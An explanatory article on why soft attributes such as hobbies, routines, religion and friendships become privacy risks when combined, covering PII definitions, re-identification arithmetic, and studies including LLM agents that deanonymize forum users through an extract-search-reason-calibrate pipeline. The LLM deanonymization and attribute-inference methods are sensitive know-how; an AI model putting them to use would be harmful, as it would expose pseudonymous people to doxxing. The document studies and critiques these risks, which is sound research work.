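# Why hobbies, habits, religion and personal connections become privacy risks when combined into profiles

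## Personally identifiable information and soft attributes

Personally identifiable information, or PII, is the usual American term for information that identifies a person or can be linked to one. Names, passport numbers and fingerprints are standard examples. But people mostly know other kinds of facts about each other, such as what a neighbour does at weekends, when she leaves the house, where she worships and who her friends are. Such facts, which can be called "soft attributes", seldom identify anybody alone. They become a privacy risk mainly when someone combines several of them.

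Nadine, a fictional example, repairs old radios, swims at the municipal pool before work, and goes to a Quaker meeting on Sundays. Her closest friend, Paul, runs a bicycle shop. She would probably tell a stranger on a train any one of these things. Whether they count as PII depends on the definition. US practice has relied on both lists of identifiers and tests of whether a fact can be traced back to a person.

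### A list of 18 identifiers

The best-known list of identifiers comes from the Privacy Rule, which regulators wrote for medical records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). A hospital can share health data free of the rule's restrictions once it has de-identified them by removing whatever ties a record to a patient. It can do this in two ways. Under the first, a statistical expert must find, and document, that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small. Under the second, called Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes a fixed list of details about the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list appears in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online text of the regulation. It covers names; places smaller than a state (the first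 three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover); dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89; telephone, fax, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, certificate and licence numbers; email, web and IP addresses; vehicle, device and biometric identifiers; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

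Suppose Nadine has a knee operation, and a nurse writes in her file that she is a Quaker, swims every weekday morning, repairs radios as a hobby, and will go home with her friend Paul. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes Nadine's name, her town and the date of the operation. Her religion, swimming and radio repair stay in the file, because none of them is on the list of identifiers to remove and none is unique to her. Paul's name can probably stay too. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which administers the rule, explains in its guidance that only the names of patients and of their relatives, employers and household members must be removed, and Paul is none of these.

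In the same guidance, last reviewed in February 2025, HHS warns that a doctor's narrative of a patient's history or lifestyle may give a reader enough context to identify the patient. To guard against this, Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone, alone or in combination. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital fails the condition if it knowingly leaves in an occupation such as "former president of the State University", or if it knows that the researcher receiving the data would recognise a relative from an unusual series of operations. It does not fail merely because its staff have read studies on re-identifying health records, so a general awareness that hobbies and habits can identify someone when combined is not enough.

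There is still a decent argument for the list. HHS says Safe Harbor is meant to give hospitals a simple method, and a clerk can check a file for phone numbers, while nobody can check it for every detail that might identify Nadine when combined with other facts. HHS also acknowledges that either method leaves a very small but nonzero risk, and that the Privacy Rule doesn't limit how the hospital shares data once they qualify as de-identified.

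### Linked and linkable

*Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide for federal agencies, defines PII in two parts. Its wording comes from a 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office. The first part covers information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, such as a name, a Social Security number or a biometric record. The second covers anything else that is "linked or linkable to an individual", for instance details of someone's health, schooling, finances or job.

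McCallister and colleagues draw an important distinction between linked and linkable information. Information is linked if it is already held alongside other information about the same person, for instance in a closely related system with no effective barrier between the two. It is linkable if a connection is only possible, because the other information is in an unrelated system, is in public records, or can be found through an internet search. In their example, nobody could identify a person from a list of credit scores alone, but adding age, address and gender would probably make the people identifiable.

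Another of their cases, in which an organisation logs the pages its staff visit on the internal website, comes closer to a habit. The log records IP addresses but no names. A related system records which user ID had which IP address, so an administrator with access to both can work out who read what, including who looked up substance abuse programmes.

By this standard, all four facts about Nadine can be PII. Her morning swims are linked to her because the pool's membership file records them with her name. Her posts about radios under a nickname are linkable if a search for the nickname would lead a reader to her. McCallister and colleagues list religion and "activities", along with date of birth and weight, as examples of facts that may count as PII when somebody can link them to a name, a number or an address.

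US federal law has recognized since at least 2002 that people can be identified indirectly. The Federal Privacy Council's glossary takes its definition of PII from the E-Government Act of that year, which covers identity inferred "by either direct or indirect means". A 2010 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), available on the archived page *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, describes PII as "not anchored to any single category of information or technology" and calls for a case-by-case assessment of the risk. In the Evidence Act of 2018, Congress told agencies that publish data to consider whether a dataset that poses no risk alone would pose one when combined with other data. The Military Health System's *What is Personally Identifiable Information (PII)?* (2021) states that "non-PII can become PII whenever additional information is made publicly available".

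The current federal wording, from OMB's 2016 revision of Circular A-130, combines the two parts of the 2010 definition into one. PII is now information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, alone or in combination with other information linked or linkable to a specific person. On a plain reading, this changes the test slightly. Nadine's swimming was PII under the 2010 wording because it was linked to her, but under the 2016 wording it is PII if it helps someone identify her.

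Official definitions have long covered soft attributes, yet people kept working from lists. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey of attacks on datasets, Powar and Beresford partly explain why. Early laws, including HIPAA and a Californian law on data breaches, named types of data already known to be used for identification. Powar and Beresford argue that no such list can be complete, because nobody could list every item that might turn out to be unique to one person. They read the part of NIST's definition that covers linkable information as "a principle, rather than a prescription". But people still associate the term PII with particular types of data, so much so that it is losing ground to "personal data", the broader term in European law.

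The rest of the explanation is probably that agencies were worried about identity theft. In its 2023 guide to de-identifying government datasets, NIST describes the federal policies of 2007 to 2010, including its own earlier guide, as aimed at information that criminals could use directly for identity theft. A Social Security number is much more useful to a thief than the fact that its owner is a Quaker.

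### Identifying facts and sensitive facts

When people ask whether a fact is private, they often confuse whether it identifies someone with whether it would hurt that person if others knew it.

Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers both help establish who a record describes. NIST defines a direct identifier as an attribute that alone identifies one person within a specific context, such as a passport number. A quasi-identifier, sometimes called an indirect identifier, identifies someone only in combination with other variables, as a date of birth does. The distinction became pressing in the 1990s, when agencies were releasing files of individual records with little more than names and Social Security numbers removed. Researchers found that they could re-identify people by combining the remaining details. The distinction has since become harder to maintain. NIST now accepts that "all information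 is potentially identifying information", so an expert has to judge which facts are likely enough to identify somebody to need protection.

A sensitive attribute, such as a health condition, is a fact whose exposure can harm a person whether or not it identifies them. McCallister and colleagues advise agencies to treat how easily data identify people and how sensitive each field is as separate factors when deciding how much protection a file needs. They also advise agencies to consider the sensitivity of information that is not PII. For example, a common diagnosis does not identify any of the people who share it, but one of them could still lose a job because of it. A work phone number in a public staff directory identifies its owner without harming anyone.

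Nadine's faith is sensitive, but it identifies her only weakly because a great many people share any given religion. A US Census Bureau policy cited by McCallister and colleagues lists religion as a sensitive topic, along with politics, sexual orientation and mental health, and EU law gives it special protection. How weakly religion identifies someone depends on the setting. Knowing that a person is a Quaker is more identifying in a town with one small meeting than in a national survey, where it reveals little about who they are.

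Hobbies and habits rarely identify a person on their own. According to HHS, re-identifying a record requires a distinguishing fact, another source that attaches names to the same fact, such as a voter register, and a way to match the two. No public register lists the people who repair radios, but a forum where hobbyists post under their real names comes fairly close. A routine is more useful for matching than a passing interest because it repeats. HHS treats details that stay constant, such as a birth date, as riskier than details that vary, such as a blood glucose reading, and a woman who swims at the same hour every weekday gives observers the same detail each time.

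How sensitive a piece of information is also depends on its context. McCallister and colleagues imagine an organisation with three lists that hold the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. The first list is of newsletter subscribers, the second of people who have applied for retirement benefits, and the third of people who work undercover for the police. The likely harm from a leak rises from low for the first list to high for the third. Similarly, Nadine can safely chat about her morning swim with the lifeguard, but she could be in danger if a violent former partner learned of it.

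Nadine's friendship with Paul differs from her other attributes because it concerns two people. Al-Fedaghi (2018), in *Privacy Things*, asks whether the datum "John loves Alice" is about John or Alice. Definitions of PII refer to "an individual", so they don't readily settle this. When Nadine mentions Paul, she discloses something about him without his consent. His name is a direct identifier of him, or nearly one, and also a quasi-identifier of Nadine, since anyone who finds Paul can look for her in a short list of his friends. Selvam and Ghosh (2025), in *PANORAMA*, a collection of synthetic profiles for privacy research, class a spouse's name as a quasi-identifier on similar reasoning. The harm from revealing a connection depends almost entirely on who the other person is.

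### The label and the argument

"Soft attribute" is a working label, not a legal term. There are already many names for personal data, and Al-Fedaghi counts at least eleven in a single paper by two other researchers. The closest existing terms are "quasi-identifier", also called "indirect identifier", and "sensitive personal information", a term from Californian privacy law. Neither quite fits. "Quasi-identifier" covers how Nadine's radios might help someone find her, but not what they might suggest about her. "Sensitive personal information" covers her religion, but not the radios or the swimming. The looser label is useful because the same fact can do different kinds of damage depending on what other information someone combines it with.

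The case for treating such facts as a privacy risk has four steps.

1. **Facts combine to identify.** Many people fit any one of the facts about Nadine. Far fewer fit all four, and within one town she may be the only person who does.

2. **Facts predict other facts.** A profile can give away something Nadine never told anyone, such as how she votes. This needs no puzzle about identity, because the person making the prediction may have known her name from the start. NIST defines attribute disclosure as learning confidential information about someone without necessarily identifying them, and Powar and Beresford note that the target need not even be in the dataset that supports the inference. Someone who showed that hobbies rarely single people out would therefore not have shown that hobbies are safe.

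3. **Someone can gather them cheaply.** The four facts probably sit in four places: a forum, a swimming app, a newsletter, Paul's photographs. Scattering protects Nadine as long as collecting them takes an investigator several days. It also affects what counts as PII, since McCallister and colleagues call information linkable when the other source is readily obtainable. As searching gets cheaper, more facts meet that description, although nothing about the facts has changed.

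4. **Somebody uses the profile.** An employer, an insurer, an advertiser or a fraudster treats Nadine differently because of it, perhaps on the strength of a wrong guess, and she has little chance of working out which of the things she said on the train was responsible.

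## How ordinary facts combine to identify one person

An anonymity set is the group of people who match everything known about an unnamed person. A rough estimate of its size needs only the population and the share of people for whom each fact is true:

expected matches = population × share with the first fact × share with the second fact × …

Suppose someone posts under a nickname on a local forum in a city of 1,000,000 people. Over a year she mentions a faith that one resident in 100 holds, a kind of night job that one in 100 has, and a hobby that one in 50 pursues. At least 10,000 residents match any one of these facts, but if the traits are unrelated, only about two match all three.

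| Fact | Share of residents | People left | Bits supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1,000,000 | |
| Faith | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 6.64 |
| Night job | 1 in 100 | 100 | 6.64 |
| Hobby | 1 in 50 | 2 | 5.64 |

The last column shows the same calculation in bits. One bit of information halves a group, so a fact that is true of one person in 100 supplies log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. Singling out one person in a million takes log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. The three facts supply 18.9 bits, which is one bit short and leaves about two people. Bits are convenient because they can be added, while shares have to be multiplied. If the poster also reveals her star sign, that adds another 3.6 bits.

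The other residents who fit all three facts protect the poster's identity, and there are about two of them on average. If the facts are scattered at random, there is a 14% chance that nobody else fits, and an attacker who picks blindly among the matches will be right about 43% of the time. A fourth fact, true of one person in 50, would cut the expected number of others to 0.04, and the poster would then be the only match about 96% of the time.

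### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the proportions assumes that the facts are unrelated. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 26-year-old Italian woman who writes that she is autistic and has social anxiety. Italy has roughly 369,000 women of that age, and about 0.25% of women are autistic, which leaves 922. About 10% of people have social anxiety, so simple multiplication gives 93. But roughly half of autistic people have social anxiety, so the right answer is 461. Similarly, if a hospital in the imaginary city recruits night staff through the poster's congregation, and one member in ten works nights, the three facts leave 20 people instead of two.

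A combination of facts can also be rarer than multiplying their separate shares suggests. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes a Chicago ZIP code that was mainly a retirement community, where fewer than 12 residents were under 65. Living there and being 40 are each ordinary, but a 40-year-old who lives there stands out. Sweeney concludes that one has to count combinations in the whole population, because the shares of the separate facts don't predict how common a combination is.

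Often nobody can count the people who share a trait. Census offices publish figures on age and occupation, but there are no official statistics on people who repair old radios. An attacker has to guess what share of the population has each trait, and the errors multiply. If the guesses for three traits are each half the true share, multiplying them gives an eighth of the correct result.

A unique match in a dataset can also be the wrong person, because the dataset may not include everyone. If an attacker finds exactly one Quaker who buys radio valves in a leaked customer file, it may not be Nadine. She may never have shopped there, and another Quaker with the same hobby may have. Organisations that release data rely on this doubt when they publish only a sample of their records. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets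 using generative models*, weakened that defence with a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct, even when the dataset is very incomplete. Across 210 populations, the model scored 0.84 to 0.97 at distinguishing unique people from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to the model, 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

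### Estimating the size of the crowd

Data owners apply the idea of an anonymity set through a rule called k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. To make a file 5-anonymous, its owner coarsens or deletes values until at least five records share each remaining combination, for instance by replacing birth dates with birth years and towns with counties. The owner has to decide in advance which columns could help identify someone, and may miss one. The rule also hides only which record belongs to whom. If all five people in a group have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that Nadine is among them can learn her diagnosis.

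People who post on a forum have no dataset in which to count how many others match the facts they reveal. Zheng and colleagues therefore built BRANCH, a method in which a large language model (LLM) estimates this number, k, from the text of a post. The model first picks out the personal facts and orders them so that the statistics are easy to find. For example, the share of women among technology workers is easier to look up than the share of technology workers among women. The model then arranges the facts in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts change the likelihood of others. It uses the network to decide which shares to estimate given an earlier fact and which to treat as independent. Finally, it estimates each share and multiplies them.

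One example is a post by a woman in a town of 100,000 people who works in technology, has no landlord, and is on maternity leave with a baby son. BRANCH starts with the 5% of residents who work in technology, then narrows that group to the 48% who own their home or live with their parents, the 20% of those who are women, and the 10% of those women who have a newborn son, leaving 48 people. An LLM that only reasoned step by step estimated 400, partly because it assumed that half of the town's technology workers were women.

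Zheng and colleagues had annotators work out k, the number of people who fit the details disclosed, by hand for Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. BRANCH came within a factor of five of the annotators' figure 73% of the time, against 59% for the same model reasoning step by step. That margin is generous when k is small, since an estimate of five counts as correct even if only the poster fits the description. In another 12% of cases, BRANCH overestimated k by more than a factor of five, making the post look safer than it was.

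Zheng and colleagues also caution that even when k = 1, a stranger on the internet usually could not identify the poster, because most of the facts in a post do not appear next to a name in any public database. Someone who knows her, or knows about the event she describes, could recognise her.

### From a unique record to a name

Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender. Hospital records that states passed on to researchers and companies often left out names but included ZIP code, birth date and gender. Cambridge's five ZIP codes, two genders and 100 years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, far more than the city's 54,805 voters. According to *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011), the list was enough to pick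 out the governor's hospital record from a database of 135,000 patients.

Using 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that the combination of ZIP code, gender and full date of birth was probably unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the figure was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

Sweeney's well-known estimate that gender, ZIP code and date of birth uniquely identify 87% of Americans may be too high. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, though he suspected that the 1990 tables by ZIP code gave ages only in five-year bands. Golle counted the people of each gender and birth year in each ZIP code and assumed that birthdays fall evenly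 over the year. If n people share a gender, birth year and ZIP code, the chance that none of the others has a given person's birthday is (364/365)^(n−1). For Americans under 50, the median n was about 200, which gives a 58% chance of being unique.

The formula also depends heavily on the exact date of birth. Golle found that ZIP code, gender and year of birth together singled out only 0.2% of the population.

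More than a third of Americans were not unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth in Golle's count, even though those facts supply enough bits in principle to identify everyone. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that they supply about 29.7 bits, while picking one person out of the US population takes fewer than 29. Many people were not unique because the population is unevenly spread across the possible combinations. In College Station, Texas, a university town, a 19-year-old woman shared her age, gender and ZIP code with 3,744 others. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) show in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that the popular rule that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth holds only if every combination of facts is equally common. In their model, facts that supply 40 bits on average could identify 99% of the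 world's population or only 45%, depending on how unevenly people are spread.

A person can also have a unique combination of facts and still not be named. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a later test by Sweeney's team on volunteers who had shared their DNA data with the Personal Genome Project. Of these, 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and gender. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team named 241 of them (42%), and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

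Film ratings, which are much closer to a hobby than standard quasi-identifiers such as birth dates, can also help identify a person. For the Netflix Prize competition, Netflix published the ratings of about half a million subscribers without their names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that an attacker who knew a few of someone's ratings and their approximate dates could find the rest of that person's record. Their method gives more weight to films that few people rate, tolerates small errors in stars and dates, and accepts the best match only if it scores much higher than the others. When they tried it on public profiles from the film site IMDb, they found only two matches among 50 people, neither of them verified, according to El Emam and colleagues.

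In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) re-ran the attack on pools of 1,000 Netflix subscribers, with deliberate errors in some of the star ratings and dates. Given eight of a subscriber's ratings, the original method found the right record about 98% of the time. Given two, it succeeded 56% or 60% of the time, depending on its settings. OpenAI's GPT-5, given only general instructions in plain English, reached 79% with two ratings, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did no better than the original method. Finding the right record in a pool of 1,000 is far easier than finding it in Netflix's full file.

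Routines identify people too. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. According to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, four points would single out at least 73% of people in a dataset of 20 million, and five points at least 90%. These tests usually draw the points at random from someone's movements. An attacker would learn much less from four of Nadine's morning swims than from four random points, since anyone else who swims there every weekday morning would match all four.

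All of these methods become less accurate as the crowd grows, some much more than others. In a 2025 paper, Rocher and colleagues measured the share of people a method matches correctly, counting someone narrowed down to a group of four as a quarter of a match. They fitted a curve to results from small tests and used it to forecast results in larger populations. A method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Recognising authors by their writing style loses accuracy in roughly this way. Face recognition loses very little, and they forecast that a good system could correctly identify 62% of everyone on Earth from a single photograph of each.

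### Matching accounts with language models

Most of these attacks needed data already arranged in columns. Forum posts are not arranged this way, which long protected people who wrote under nicknames because a person had to read the posts and follow up the clues. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) showed that language models can do this work cheaply.

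In their first experiment, the researchers used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that each identification could be checked. An LLM summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and links but kept institutions, demographic details, interests and the names of people the user was connected to. An LLM agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

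Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on people who had been promised some anonymity. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the researchers ran the agent on the 33 who talked about their past research. It named 11. After checking by hand, the researchers judged nine of the names correct. For the other two, the interview contradicted the academic's profile. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the nine. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen's summary for general readers, gives the result as nine out of 125, which better reflects the risk to a typical interviewee.

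An agent that searches the web is hard to study because much depends on the search engine. For larger tests, the researchers built a four-stage pipeline.

1. Extract: an LLM turns a person's posts into a short profile of facts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Search: software converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest.
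3. Reason: an LLM compares the shortlist with the target and picks the likeliest candidate or none, and in most of the tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker keeps only the matches above some threshold. A higher threshold means fewer wrong names and more people missed.

Researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the one belonging to each person. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to the same task.

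| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The main result is the rise from 0.1% to 45.1%, but it slightly overstates the new method's advantage. The older method used a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, and was not designed for this task. The rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is more informative because the only change is that a model reasons about the shortlist.

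Another of their experiments comes closest to testing a hobby alone. They split the Reddit activity of 9,781 film fans between the main film forum and smaller ones, kept only the reviews, and tried to match the two halves. At 90% precision, they matched 8.5% of all users, 3.1% of those who had mentioned just one film on both sides, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. So a shared taste in films usually isn't enough for a match, but someone who talks about films a great deal reveals nearly as much as someone who talks about work.

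Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News profiles were easier than average to identify. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more than someone who is. The researchers expect to identify a smaller share of ordinary users, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common, so an attacker could still trust the answers. That argument is only partly convincing, because if the agent still made 25 mistakes but got 50 people right instead of 226, only two thirds of its answers would be correct. Some of the success may also come from memorization, since the models' training data probably included Hacker News posts.

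Most of the tests also guaranteed that the target was somewhere in the pool. An attacker rarely knows this, and without that guarantee most matches can be wrong. Suppose a method finds 45% of the people who are in the pool and wrongly names somebody for 1% of those who aren't. If only one target in 10,000 is in the pool, then out of a million targets the method gets 45 right and about 10,000 wrong.

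To test this, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users whose second account was missing from the pool. They calculate that if only one in 10,000 people had a match, an attacker using a strict threshold could still find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. This estimate is unreliable because that precision requires the method to wrongly match only about one in a million of the people with no match, and a test on 5,000 people can't measure a rate that low. If the true rate of false matches were one in 5,000, more than nine in ten of the method's answers would be wrong.

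Their projections for larger crowds need similar caution. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% to 55% as the Hacker News pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates. They extend this trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale to project recall of about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. Rocher and colleagues tested similar extrapolations on many identification methods and found large errors in both directions.

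### The case against alarm

Some researchers think that people exaggerate the risk of re-identification. The best-known evidence is a 2011 review by El Emam and colleagues, who searched for every published attack in which someone had actually re-identified people and found 14. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, but many of the datasets were small and the plausible range ran from 5% to 48%. Only two of the 14 attacks used data that the owner had de-identified to a recognised standard. In one of these, which the Department of Health and Human Services commissioned to test its own Safe Harbor rule, researchers correctly identified two of 15,000 patients (0.013%).

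El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence showed mainly that badly de-identified data are easy to re-identify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* similarly calls Sweeney's work on the genome volunteers important but no indictment of de-identification. The reviewers had an interest in the question. In a 2015 correction, they disclosed that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics and that all four reviewers did paid consulting on de-identification. That doesn't make their count wrong, and they acknowledged that unpublished attacks could shift the average either way.

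The 2026 results answer some of these complaints. One was that the attacks were small, but one of the new searches covered 89,000 accounts. Another concerned AOL's 2006 release of searches by more than half a million users. Reporters identified one woman, but El Emam and colleagues pointed out that this was fairly trivial because she had searched for her own name and town. Ko and colleagues went back to the AOL data and removed histories that gave people away like that. From the rest, they chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or niche interests. An agent with web access identified ten of the 40 people, using clues that included unusual project titles and competitions, and the researchers could support each identification with public evidence. Because they chose promising histories, we can't infer much from the result about how many AOL users are identifiable, but it does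 show that people can be identified even if they haven't searched for their own names.

El Emam and colleagues argued that attackers seldom bother with data when they have little chance of success. That argument is much weaker when an attempt costs a few dollars and the attacker can ignore the people the software fails to find.

Their central complaint still stands, however. Nobody had de-identified the Hacker News profiles to anything like the Safe Harbor standard, and the researchers deliberately left in institutions and the names of connected people. The new results don't overturn the figure of two in 15,000 for the kind of records the department tested, but that figure is weak evidence about soft attributes. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, none of the six attacks on health data in the review involved clinical text,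 which is where a nurse would write down a patient's faith and hobbies. The same article argues that hospitals can keep the risk low by letting researchers use records only in a secure system where they can't link them to other data. This is a good solution for hospitals, but it doesn't protect people whose posts are already public.

The 2026 results also don't show that most people are easy to find. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, most of whom aren't scientists. Only 43 matches (3.4%) held up when the search was repeated, and Wen and Li had no way to confirm those. To test the models against known answers, they then built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models correctly named 47% to 48% of these people. Wen and Li warn that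 this isn't the risk for the general population, since everyone in the test had a public presence to find. Within this group, the models' confident answers correctly named 51% of the professors on average, but only 6% of the actors, who share their credits with large casts.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, found a similar divide when they tried to link anonymous chatbot conversations to users' earlier ones. They could link at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people who used a chatbot for coding, but for at most about 10% of general users. Unlike most of Lermen and colleagues' tests, theirs included people with no match, and to reach these rates they had to accept a false match for one in ten of those people.

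## How ordinary facts predict sensitive traits

A political campaign can get Nadine's name and address from the voter list. If its staff use her hobbies and routines to work out how she votes, they learn something she never told them. This is called attribute inference, and removing names from a dataset doesn't prevent it when the person guessing already has the name.

Rare facts help an attacker identify someone, but to predict a trait, the attacker needs facts that are more common among people who have the trait than among people who don't. Suppose one person in 1,000 repairs old radios, on the political left and right alike. Knowing that Nadine has this hobby would help a lot in identifying her but give no hint of how she votes. Knowing that she likes a singer whom a third of the country likes would do little to identify her, but it could help predict her vote if the singer is more popular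 on one side.

### Adding up weak clues

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio: the share of people with the trait who show the clue, divided by the share of people without the trait who show it. If 50% of people with some health condition buy a certain product, and 10% of everyone else does, the ratio is 5. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the clue on the odds that a person has the trait:

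odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Suppose 2% of people have a condition, and three clues are 5, 4 and 3 times as common among people who have it as among people who don't. If the clues are independent within each group, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the ratios multiply to 60.

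| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| First clue (ratio 5) | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| Second clue (ratio 4) | 20 to 49 | 29% |
| Third clue (ratio 3) | 60 to 49 | 55% |

Even the strongest clue leaves the condition unlikely, at 9%. All three together make it more likely than not.

In practice, clues tend to overlap. Someone who buys mineral supplements may also buy unscented soap because she likes health shops, so the second purchase adds little information. If the three clues together multiply the odds by only 12 instead of 60, the odds are 12 to 49 and the probability is about 20%. Someone who ignored the overlap and multiplied the separate ratios would estimate 55%.

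Clues that strongly predict a condition can still produce many wrong guesses. Suppose 200 people in a town of 10,000 have the condition, and three clues together fit 12% of them and 0.2% of everyone else. The combination is then 60 times as common among people with the condition. It picks out 24 people who have it and about 20 who don't, and misses the other 176 who have it. If the clues overlap and instead fit 1% of everyone else, they pick out the same 24 people and 98 who don't have the condition, so about four in five guesses are wrong.

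How reliably clues predict a trait depends heavily on how common the trait is. Suppose a set of clues is 60 times as common among people with a trait as among people without it. Someone who matches those clues has a probability above 98% of having the trait if half the town has it, but only about 6% if one person in 1,000 does. An attacker can therefore predict how someone votes much more reliably than whether they have an uncommon illness, even with equally good clues.

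### Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) made this kind of prediction famous. The study used the pages, products and musicians that people had "liked" on Facebook. Its 58,466 American volunteers had used a Facebook application called myPersonality and shared their profiles, Likes (170 each on average) and psychological test scores.

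The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a volunteer had liked something. They then used singular value decomposition to reduce the columns to 100 underlying patterns of taste, or 30 where they had fewer people to work with, and gave each volunteer a score on every pattern. They trained a regression model to weight these scores, using volunteers whose traits they knew, and tested it on volunteers they had held back.

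| Trait | Area under the curve | Make-up of the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual orientation, men | 0.88 | 4.3% gay |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 65% liberal |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 90% Christian |
| Sexual orientation, women | 0.75 | 2.4% lesbian |
| Drug use | 0.65 to 0.73 | 21% users |

Kosinski and colleagues report one range for drug use, drinking, smoking and being single. They had data on drug use from only 856 people.

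The paper's summary says that the model tells gay from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". This means that if someone picks one gay man and one heterosexual man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a graph of the share of gay men the model catches against the share of heterosexual men it wrongly flags as the threshold moves. It is not the percentage of men the model classifies correctly. An employer wondering about one member of staff doesn't have a pair of men known to include exactly one gay man.

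Later accounts often omit this distinction. A 2016 article, *Toward Psychoinformatics*, describes the study as predicting sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases". The percentage of correct predictions would be a poor measure here, because guessing that every man in the sample was heterosexual would be right 95.7% of the time.

How often the model's guesses would be right depends on the shape of the curve, but a rough estimate is possible if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Among 10,000 men like those in the sample, 430 would be gay. A threshold low enough to catch half of them would also flag about 460 heterosexual men, so only about a third of the men flagged would be gay. Party allegiance is easier to predict, since with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a model with an AUC of 0.85 would be right about 77% of the time.

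The researchers took religion, politics and sexual orientation from what people had put on their own Facebook profiles, so they tested the model on people who weren't hiding the trait. People who do hide it may also choose their Likes more carefully, which could make the trait harder to predict. The religion test covered only Christians and Muslims, so it doesn't show whether the model could identify members of a smaller group, such as Quakers.

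In the study, Likes could help predict a trait without having any obvious connection to it. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied mostly on less informative but more popular Likes, such as Britney Spears and the television series *Desperate Housewives*. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. People can avoid posting about a subject they want to keep private, but they wouldn't know that liking curly fries could reveal something about them. Even one random Like gave some information, and each additional Like added less, as one would expect from overlapping clues.

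### The Target story

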